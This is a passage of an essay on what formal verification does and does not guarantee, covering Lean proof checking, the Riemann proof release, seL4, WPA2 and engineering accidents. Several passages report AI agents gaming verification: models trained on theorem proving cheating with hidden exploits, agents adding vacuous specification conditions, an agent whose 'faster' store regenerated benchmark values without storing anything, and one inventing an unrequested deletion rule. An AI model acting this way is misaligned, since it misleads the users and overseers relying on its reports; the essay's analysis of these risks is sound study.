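| Theorem that says something other than its title | A reader | All of these |

Checking tools can catch some misleading Lean proofs, but not all of them. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous writer Sonny, demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files. All seven build successfully, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one calls 1 a prime number. Two of these six misleading files use axioms or placeholders, which the axiom listing reveals. Another skips the kernel, so rechecking the file with a kernel exposes it. The other three change definitions or types, for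 example by giving a familiar symbol a new meaning. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker, accept those three because what they prove is true under the changed definitions.

The number of checkers has grown quickly since the summer. In November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, was running 36, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. Its tests include 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel and nanoda rejected them all, but nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one. The Collatz trick is now a permanent test there, and one checker still failed it. Anyone who wants to confirm a proof with a second checker therefore has to choose that checker with some care.

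### Checking the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The communities had checked four things, none of which required anyone to follow the argument.

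They began with the statement. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. It is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that wherever else it is 0, the real part of s is ½. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is that for every complex number s:

ζ(s) = 0 and s ≠ 1 and s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ⇒ Re(s) = ½

The statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because Lean assigns a value to zeta at 1, as it does to division by zero, while ordinary mathematics leaves both undefined. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published an account of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

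The second check was that the code compiles, which can be difficult with proofs of this size. The mathematician who writes the blog Xena ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and they all obtained the same exported file.

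Next, the communities confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. They wrote a separate file containing only the statement and relying only on Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using Comparator and a second, independent tool. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Without this check, someone could have changed the definition of zeta in a private copy of Mathlib and left the statement looking the same.

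Finally, Sutherland checked the proof itself and found that it depends only on the three standard axioms. He gave the exported file, about 62 gigabytes, to several checkers. nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes. lean4lean checked all 175,187 parts of the proof, although five needed more steps than it allows by default. Lean's own kernel was still checking the file that evening but had accepted it by the time of the communities' statement.

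Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a proof of a false statement, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. These formal proofs would also rule out a flaw in Lean's logic, which all the checkers would otherwise share. Breitner wrote con-leche in response to the summer's kernel bugs. On 30 July, two days after Gopinathan's report, he asked Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. That version was too slow, but work on it led to the later one, which checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

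An older release of con-leche declined to check the Riemann proof because the proof contains a kind of definition that the release didn't support. Declining is the safe way for a checker to fail. The verified checkers still run on unverified hardware, but a false proof would have had to get past several programs, written in different languages and run on many people's machines.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so AI from the same company helped write the proof and check it. This matters little because he published the files and commands, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check in a few minutes.

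### A wager on the next proof

The Riemann proof had the unusual advantages of a famous short statement and dozens of volunteers. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a bad proof will get through within a year. For Max to win, an AI-generated proof must pass Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend some time examining and discussing it, and its flaw must still take at least 48 hours to find. Kumar's disproof wouldn't have qualified, because anyone who reviewed it could find the trick.

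Max argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, that such training consistently produces models that cheat, and that reviewers can't expect to recognise every clever exploit. Thomas writes Lean metaprograms, the kind of code such exploits often use. He agrees that AI will find and exploit more bugs, but he thinks they will be hard to hide from people who know where to look. For example, Lean's front end immediately rejects the faulty Collatz definition if it is written as ordinary source code. An attacker would need an object that looks normal however it is inspected, and the commands that make tampering possible are distinctive enough to search for.

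Thomas has the better argument about kernel bugs, especially now that verified checkers exist. But Max's argument is stronger if the flaw is a subtly wrong statement, a case Thomas admits his analysis barely addresses.

### Whether the statement is the right one

The Xena post gives an example of a wrong statement. At first sight, this looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

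But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone can write it in Lean, but nobody can prove it in a sound system, so an AI that tried to prove it would fail and somebody would discover the mistake.

Mistakes that make a statement weaker are more dangerous. Suppose an AI states Fermat's Last Theorem for positive integers but only for exponents divisible by 4. This version is true and much easier to prove than the full theorem, because it follows from the case n = 4, which Fermat proved in the seventeenth century. The kernel and all the other checkers would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that most exponents are missing.

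The Riemann release contains similar risks. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge proved corresponding statements about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta. Mathlib didn't supply these statements, so the release has its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part 0, so the statement has to exclude that line with a strict inequality. Leaving those zeros in would have made the statement false and so impossible to prove, but if Alpöge had excluded too much, he could have had a valid proof of a weaker theorem.

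A formal statement is harder to read when it depends on many definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, nobody is known to claim to have checked all of these definitions, and by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

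That is good evidence that no wrong definition has left a real group off the theorem's list, because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list and would be false if one were missing. But a definition that lets in too much would make the list longer and the theorem weaker, and the theorem would still be provable.

Sometimes the formal proof published with a paper proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. So a reader who sees a paper with Lean code can't assume that anyone has formally checked the main result. The 13 percent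 isn't the rate at which AI misstates theorems, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

The formal version of a theorem from a mathematics paper can be checked against the paper's statement in ordinary language. When an AI writes both a program and its specification, there may be only a sentence or two from the user to check the specification against. The agents that built lean-zip, for example, also stated its theorems, one of which would hold even if the compressor did nothing. Vacuous specifications are also a risk, since an agent rewarded for finished proofs benefits from adding any condition that makes a proof easier.

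### A store that didn't store

Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names called keys and retrieves them later. The agent produced a version that had six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. But the benchmark's values were predictable, and the new version generated them again on request instead of storing them.

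Suppose the benchmark always saves 7 × k under the key k. A program that ignores every request to save and returns 7 × k for every key k will never fail the benchmark. But if a customer saves 12 under the key 5 and asks for it back, the program returns 35.

A formal specification would normally have prevented this. It would require that, for every key k and value v, looking up k after saving v under it returns v. A proof would have to cover the customer's 12 as well as the benchmark's 35. But if the agent also writes the environment model and bases it on the benchmark, the model may include the assumption that v = 7 × k. Under that assumption, the program that stores nothing meets the specification, and the proof is valid.

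The case involves both gaps in the two-gap framework. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever clients give it, and the model of the workload was wrong. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to state the requirement either. They point out that more realistic test values would have narrowed the model gap but left the requirement unwritten. Random values would probably have caught this agent, but they might not catch one that keeps values only in memory and loses them in a crash, which "put and get values" doesn't forbid.

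An agent can also add a requirement that nobody wanted. In another example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent invents a rule that the store should delete entries older than thirty days. If that rule ends up in the specification, a proof will confirm that the program deletes the entries. They warn that adding more AI reviewers can't eliminate such risks if they all work from the same incomplete documents. A reviewer has to know that customers expect to find last year's entries to object to the rule.

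## Records of verified systems in long use

Long use can reveal a wrong requirement or a false assumption without anyone searching for it. For example, a data store that deletes entries after thirty days may pass every review, but a customer who wants last year's data will notice. Such errors can also go unnoticed for years if they cause no visible problems.

### What seL4 still assumes

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, its developers finished proving that its C code does what its specification says. The table summarises seL4's published list of assumptions.

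| Assumption | Size or scope | State |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, similar elsewhere | Remains |
| The boot code starts the kernel correctly | About 1,200 lines | Remains |
| Managing caches and address translation doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour | Code in the assembly layer | Remains |
| The hardware behaves as the model describes | All platforms | Remains |
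| No device overwrites the kernel | Devices with direct memory access | Remains |
| The model includes every channel that can leak information | Proof of secrecy only | False, as the developers acknowledge |
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | The verified C code | Replaced by proof on some platforms |

Instead of verifying the compiler, the developers of seL4 used an automatic tool to prove that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does. This works only with certain compiler settings. It also relies on solvers that give less assurance than the proof assistant Isabelle, so users must trust those solvers instead of the compiler.

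A device with direct memory access, such as a network card, bypasses the processor and can overwrite the kernel if its driver gives it a wrong address. The seL4 developers therefore say that anyone who wants the proof to apply must also verify the drivers for such devices. Many machines have a unit that limits which addresses a device can reach, but no verified version of seL4 accounts for it.

The list also shows where a hidden assumption could remain. The kernel controls the tables that translate memory addresses, and these can affect its own access to memory. The developers worked out which conditions the kernel must meet for memory to behave normally, and proved that it meets them. But Isabelle can't check whether they thought of every condition, and they acknowledge that readers have to trust them on this.

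### Timing channels

seL4's proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing. Two programs that share no memory may still share a cache. If one fills the cache and then measures how long its own data take to load, it can learn which parts the other program has used. Spectre depends on a channel of this sort.

Researchers have built a defence for seL4 called time protection, which divides some of this hidden hardware state between programs and clears the rest when the processor switches programs. Liang (2025) reviews the progress in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. The first version, from 2019, left some channels open on existing processors. Other researchers then added an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor to clear the remaining state, and a 2023 version of seL4 uses that instruction to close all the known channels of this kind.

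Proving that the defence works is harder. The kernel uses the cache too, so the proof must show that at certain times the kernel accesses only addresses in the right partition. In November 2025, no such proof existed. Liang demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel, the code that looks up and updates programs' access rights, and argued that the method would extend to the rest.

### Which seL4 has the proofs

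The name "seL4" covers many versions of the kernel for different machines. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists nine combinations of processor, board and settings, two of which have unfinished proofs of the C code. Only the configuration for an Arm board called Sabre Lite has proofs of the C code, the machine code, integrity (programs can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (programs can't read data without permission). The RISC-V configuration has all of these except the machine code proof. The configuration for 64-bit Intel-type processors has only the C code proof, which doesn't cover the fast path, a set of shortcuts for common operations.

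seL4's proofs now cover more than they did when its developers wrote an earlier list of caveats. At that time, the proofs for RISC-V and for the version with better support for real-time systems were both in progress. The proofs for the real-time version are still unfinished.

Users can run seL4 in configurations that its proofs don't cover, and so without the guarantees that made it well known. The July 2024 release notes list a fix for a fault that let an ordinary program crash the whole kernel. The fault was in an unverified configuration that combines several processor cores with support for virtual machines. The kernel followed a pointer that didn't point to anything, a type of error that the proofs rule out in verified configurations.

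seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional fault in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since they completed the proof in 2009. A sound proof already rules out such faults, so this record mainly supports the soundness of the proof and its tools. A second finding is more informative about assumptions. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, and they give hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code as examples. The leak that Anna Lyons discovered in 2012 fits this pattern, because it went through a part of the processor that the hardware model omitted.

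It is harder to tell how many faults the proofs prevented. The closest comparison is with seL4's unverified configurations, which the developers say have fewer defects than normal software, but not zero. However, these configurations include difficult features such as multicore support, and the developers give no defect counts. The record also contains only faults that somebody noticed and reported. Users will probably report a crash, but are unlikely to notice another program extracting their secrets from the cache.

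### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi traffic for many years, has a record of a different kind. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router agree on a session key by exchanging four messages:

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The laptop sends another, and each side calculates the session key from both numbers and a secret they already share, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password.
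3. The router sends a second key, for messages to the whole group, and the laptop installs both keys.
4. The laptop confirms, and the router installs the session key.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the four-way handshake of IEEE 802.11i, the standard behind WPA2, secure. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key-reinstallation attack (KRACK) on it, which lets an attacker within radio range read messages without knowing the password.

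The attack exploits the counter that the laptop, like the hpke-rs library, uses to number the messages it encrypts. These numbers give the nonces, which must not repeat under the same key. Roughly speaking, the key and the nonce determine a string of bits, and the laptop encrypts a message by flipping each bit that lines up with a 1 in the string. If the string is 0110, the message 1010 becomes 1100. If the laptop uses the same key and nonce again for the message 0011, it sends 0101. An attacker can see that 1100 and 0101 differ only in the first and last bits, so the original messages differ only there too. If the attacker can guess that the first message was 1010, the second must be 0011.

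Installing a key sets the counter to zero. Normally this happens once per key, but if the laptop's confirmation gets lost, the router resends the third message and the laptop reinstalls the same key. The attacker blocks the confirmation, lets the laptop send some encrypted messages, and then passes on the router's repeated third message. The laptop resets its counter and reuses its nonces.

Vanhoef points out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the attack doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which showed that the session key stays private and that each side knows who the other is. Both properties hold during the attack. But users want their messages to be secret, and a secret key protects messages only if no nonce repeats.

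On some devices, keeping the session key secret gave no protection. A common Wi-Fi program for Linux, which Android 6.0 also used in a modified form, apparently followed a remark in the standard and cleared the key from memory after installing it. When the third handshake message arrived again, the program installed an all-zero key. Vanhoef estimated that 31.2 percent of Android devices had this fault at the time.

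### The missing step, and a second proof

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three omissions in the 2005 proof, each of which would have been enough to hide the attack:

- The model didn't include the properties of the encryption that uses the key, so a repeated nonce did no harm.
- The only counter in the model was the one for the group key. The proof said that this counter always increases, which isn't true of devices that follow the standard.
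- Each side went through its steps in a straight line, so the model couldn't return to the step that resets the counter.

A reader could easily have missed the last of these, because He and colleagues write in their abstract that the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", which might seem to include resending a lost message.

Long use didn't reveal the problem either, because a lost confirmation followed by a repeated message does no visible harm to the user's connection. Everyday use tests an assumption under ordinary conditions, but an attacker can create the rare conditions in which it fails.

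The first repairs had not been proved secure. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one repair in 2017, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways to bypass both. Some of the new attacks used sleep mode, which lets a device save power by ignoring group traffic for a while.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes repeated messages, sleep mode and all the relevant counters. They also let the attacker learn a key by obtaining two different messages encrypted with that key and the same nonce. Nonce reuse does less damage in most real cases, so a proof against this attacker also covers weaker ones. The 2020 proof again shows that the session key stays secret, but this result now also rules out harmful reuse of the key's nonces.

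Without the repairs, the KRACK attacks work in the model. After adding two of the repairs proposed by Vanhoef and Piessens, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that the two sides correctly identify each other. These repairs require a device not to reset the counter of a key that is already installed, and to delete the group key before going to sleep. The proof uses about 70 intermediate results, and a computer needs about two hours for most of them.

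Cremers and colleagues list their assumptions, one of which is that a device sends waiting messages in the order it queued them. They leave open whether an attacker can make a device reinstall an old group key and accept old group messages a second time. Their proof is about the protocol's design, so it doesn't cover mistakes in particular products. One such mistake, known as Kr00k, made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending encrypted messages after the device had disconnected.

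### Problems that nobody can solve quickly

The 2020 proof assumes that an attacker without the key can't undo the encryption unless a nonce repeats. Proofs about encryption methods themselves often rest on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Such a proof, called a reduction, shows that anyone who could break the method could also solve the problem.

Michael Rabin published an encryption method in 1979 that has an unusually simple reduction. The sender squares the message, divides by a large number N and sends the remainder. N is the product of two secret primes, and the recipient, who knows them, can work backwards from the remainder. The hard problem is finding the primes from N alone.

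Someone with a machine that could undo this encryption without the primes could use it to factor N = 77. They choose a number, say 9, and square it to get 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. Then they give the machine the 4 to decrypt. There are four possible answers, 2, 9, 68 and 75, and the 4 doesn't show which one they started with.

- If it answers 2, the difference from 9 is 7, which is one of the primes.
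- If it answers 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77.
- If it answers 9 or 68, they learn nothing and try again with another number.

Each attempt succeeds about half the time, so the chance of failing 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The same steps work for a number with hundreds of digits. So nobody can build the machine unless someone can factor N.

But the reduction doesn't show that factoring is hard. The evidence for that is that people have long tried and failed to find a fast method. Cryptographers state this assumption openly. Many proofs can depend on it, so a single discovery can weaken them all.

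### The December 2026 statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Those standards are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

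The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The US National Security Agency, which had called for a faster switch three days earlier, didn't specify the systems or the nature of the discoveries either, according to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of public-key methods, is affected. Prince knows more than he can publish, and outsiders can't tell from his advice which problem has become easier, or by how much.

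A weakness can make a problem easier to solve without making it easy, so the size of the weakness matters. If the best attack on some problem went from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, it would be about 268 million times faster but still far beyond any existing computer. Every reduction to that problem would remain valid but would guarantee less security. Until the details are public, nobody outside a small group can work out how much security any particular proof still guarantees.

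The companies also say that the weaknesses "have always existed". An assumption that no fast method exists was therefore false from the start, but the weaker assumption that no attacker knows such a method may have been true until recently, and outsiders can't tell whether it still is.

Changing to new cryptography replaces one such assumption with another. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a method for signing messages that was also designed to withstand quantum computers. No system in use was affected. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, points out that people can easily check this attack by running the code on a weaker version of HAWK to see whether it recovers the keys. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that Anthropic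 reported a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards on 30 November, and that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The December weaknesses are unrelated to that attack. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that cryptography earns trust through such research, because a method becomes more credible each time people try to break it and fail.

### What Amazon measured

A proof that a program calculates RSA correctly would remain valid even if RSA were completely broken. The program would still do what its specification says, but it would no longer keep anything secret. Brooker and Desai report proofs of this type at Amazon, where engineers made RSA encryption up to 94 percent faster on one of the company's processors and then proved the faster code correct.

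A 2025 account of formal methods at Amazon's cloud business covers about 15 years, and its clearest measurements are of speed. Engineers modelled how the Aurora database commits a change across several machines and found that it could do so in 1.5 network round trips instead of two. Such gains are a benefit of formal methods because engineers are more willing to try a risky improvement if they can check it first.

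The account contains much less information about how often assumptions fail. Modelling removed "several" design faults from the S3 storage service before release, but Brooker and Desai give no exact number and no failure rates before and after. They also don't report how often PObserve, the tool that compares a running system's logs with its model, has found a difference, which would show directly how often the code departs from the design engineers had checked. Before a large sale in 2024, engineers ran 733 experiments on Amazon's shopping site in which they deliberately caused faults, but the account doesn't include the results.

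Brooker and Desai describe a type of failure that the usual specifications don't capture well. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. If a customer's program gets no answer in time, it tries twice more. After a short interruption, every request times out, so up to 240 arrive each second. The service spends its time on requests whose senders have already given up, so the new ones time out as well. It can stay stuck long after the interruption ends, until original requests fall below about 33 per second.

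A service stuck in this way can still meet the usual specifications, because it may never give a wrong answer and may eventually recover. Amazon's engineers therefore increasingly simulate how their systems behave under load, sometimes reusing the models they wrote to check the design.

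## Accidents caused by wrong assumptions about conditions and operators

After a serious accident, investigators often establish what a machine did second by second, and what its designers had assumed. Four such investigations concerned a rocket, two types of airliner and a driverless taxi. None of these systems had a machine-checked proof. Their makers relied on safety analyses, tests and reviews, which in each case depended on a false assumption about operating conditions or people. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the accident.

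### Ariane 501: a limit that held for an older rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number in the software of the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's tilt and movement.

The number, called BH, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. If BH was too large, the conversion failed, and the specification then required the unit's processor to shut down.

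The engineers had examined every operation that might cause a conversion error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that the other three, including BH, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about BH on Ariane 4, which used almost the same unit. The rocket's horizontal speed could not bring BH near the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, and the software stopped calculating BH after that.

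Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The project's partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it allowed engineers to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure, but the makers kept the function so that the two rockets could share software.

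About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, BH exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit, which had the same hardware and software, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered sharply, and the force of the air broke it apart.

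Attempting a proof might have exposed the assumption, because a verifier that checks for overflow would have required an upper limit on BH. But the engineers could have supplied the limit that held for Ariane 4, and the proof would have succeeded. They had discussed the assumption and agreed on it. The Board found that the amount of documentation had left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

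A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would also have revealed the fault. Engineers had planned to include the real units in their simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software substitutes, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives and check each one against the limits of the equipment.

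### Warsaw: when an aircraft counts as landed

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, and 68 people survived.

Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 has reverse thrust and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and so put more weight on the wheels. Using either in flight could cause a crash, so the aircraft's software has to work out whether it is on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

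- **Ground spoilers:** each of the two main landing-gear legs carries at least 6,300 kilograms, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- **Reverse thrust:** each main leg carries at least 6,300 kilograms.

These conditions look easy to meet. The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kilograms, so the two legs together had to carry only about a fifth of its weight.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight, and the left leg did not register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The wheels had not met the speed condition either. The investigators think the aircraft was sliding on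 a film of water, probably from the start.

The pilots selected full reverse thrust about four seconds after the first touch, but they could not override the software. Even after the spoilers came out, the wheel brakes took a few more seconds to work. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

A rough calculation shows how much the nine seconds mattered. The aircraft's average deceleration once it was rolling was about 2.1 metres per second squared. At the first touch it was moving over the ground at 170 knots, or 87.5 metres per second, so stopping at that rate would have taken

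87.5² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,820 metres

and 2,030 metres of runway remained. The real margin would have been smaller, because no braking system reaches its full effect at once.

The software met its specification, but the specification relied on the false assumption that a landed aircraft soon presses firmly on both legs. However, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and said only that the design affected their actions. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing.

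The investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would have helped here, but it requires pilots to judge correctly whether they have landed. This crew believed both legs were on the runway when only one was.

### The 737 MAX: how quickly pilots respond

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. False sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

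Boeing had considered that MCAS might act by mistake. In a functional hazard assessment, it rated this failure "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US accident investigators, says Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately relieve the extra force on the controls, and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

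Boeing had reason to think this was safe, since it used the same assumptions for all its models, federal guidance supported them, and pilots had tried out the failure in a simulator. But in those tests the engineers moved only the stabilizer, without simulating a cause. A false sensor reading also shakes the pilot's control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree. The tests therefore could not show whether pilots would recognise the problem amid these warnings.

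Investigators later compared the assumed response time with actual response times. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* gives the figures from the Indonesian investigation. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) reported the guideline and the simulator result. The Ethiopian figure follows from the NTSB's account of the flight recorder.

| Response | Seconds |
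|---|---|
| Assumed in Boeing's safety assessment, according to the Indonesian report | 3 |
| Assumed in federal guidelines, according to the House report | 4 |
| Lion Air crews on the accident flight and the flight before it | About 8 |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator | More than 10 |
| Ethiopian captain's first use of the trim switches | About 12 |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, since a pilot may pull on the control column before touching the switches. But the differences are large compared with the ten seconds that the first MCAS movement lasted on the Lion Air flight. If the stabilizer moved at a steady rate, a pilot who stopped it after three seconds would have had to undo 30 percent of the movement, and one who took eight seconds would have had to undo 80 percent.

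The test pilot had called the simulated failure "catastrophic". According to CBS News, Boeing had data on this going back to 2012 and included it in six internal reports, but never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says Boeing eventually decided pilots could react within four seconds, which was one reason for the "major" rating. It also says Boeing failed to redo its safety assessments after making MCAS more powerful. The NTSB, by contrast, says pilots did a new simulator evaluation after a 2016 change, and the rating stayed the same.

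The assumptions were partly true. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault. After several MCAS movements, the captain switched off the electric trim, which stopped them. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and completed the flight. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes but didn't fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew seem to have switched the electric trim off while the nose was still hard to hold up, and then back on about half a minute before the crash. Five seconds after their last attempt to trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

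The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require all manufacturers of large airliners to consider every alert that can accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly.

### Cruise: pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped on top of her, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She suffered severe injuries.

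After a collision, the taxi's software chose a response according to the type of impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the taxi stayed where it was in some cases but pulled over out of traffic in many others. Pulling over is often sensible, because other vehicles can hit a car that has stopped in the road. Cruise's taxis had also caused conflict with the city by blocking traffic and emergency crews. Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that this term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum.

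The engineering firm Exponent analysed the accident in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software had lost accurate track of the pedestrian's position and therefore took a frontal impact for a side impact. For a side impact it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, and for this one it should have made an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it moved on to find a better place. Koopman combined the timings from Exponent's analysis and an accompanying law firm's report:

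| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because the pedestrian's body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel rotation and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

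Without the check on wheel rotation, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed the collision detection so that a taxi would stay put in the same situation. Koopman proposes that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of them should not move again without at least the approval of remote staff. Cruise's change makes the software less likely to misread this kind of impact, but Koopman's rule would also help if the software misread one in some new way.

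### People in formal models

Anyone who verifies a system that people operate has to make assumptions like Boeing's, although few papers state them. In 2013, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu reviewed the methods in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. One method is to write an operator task model, which lists the actions a person takes to reach a goal and the conditions for starting, repeating and ending each one. A tool translates this into a state machine and combines it with a model of the device. A model checker can then examine every behavior the combined model allows.

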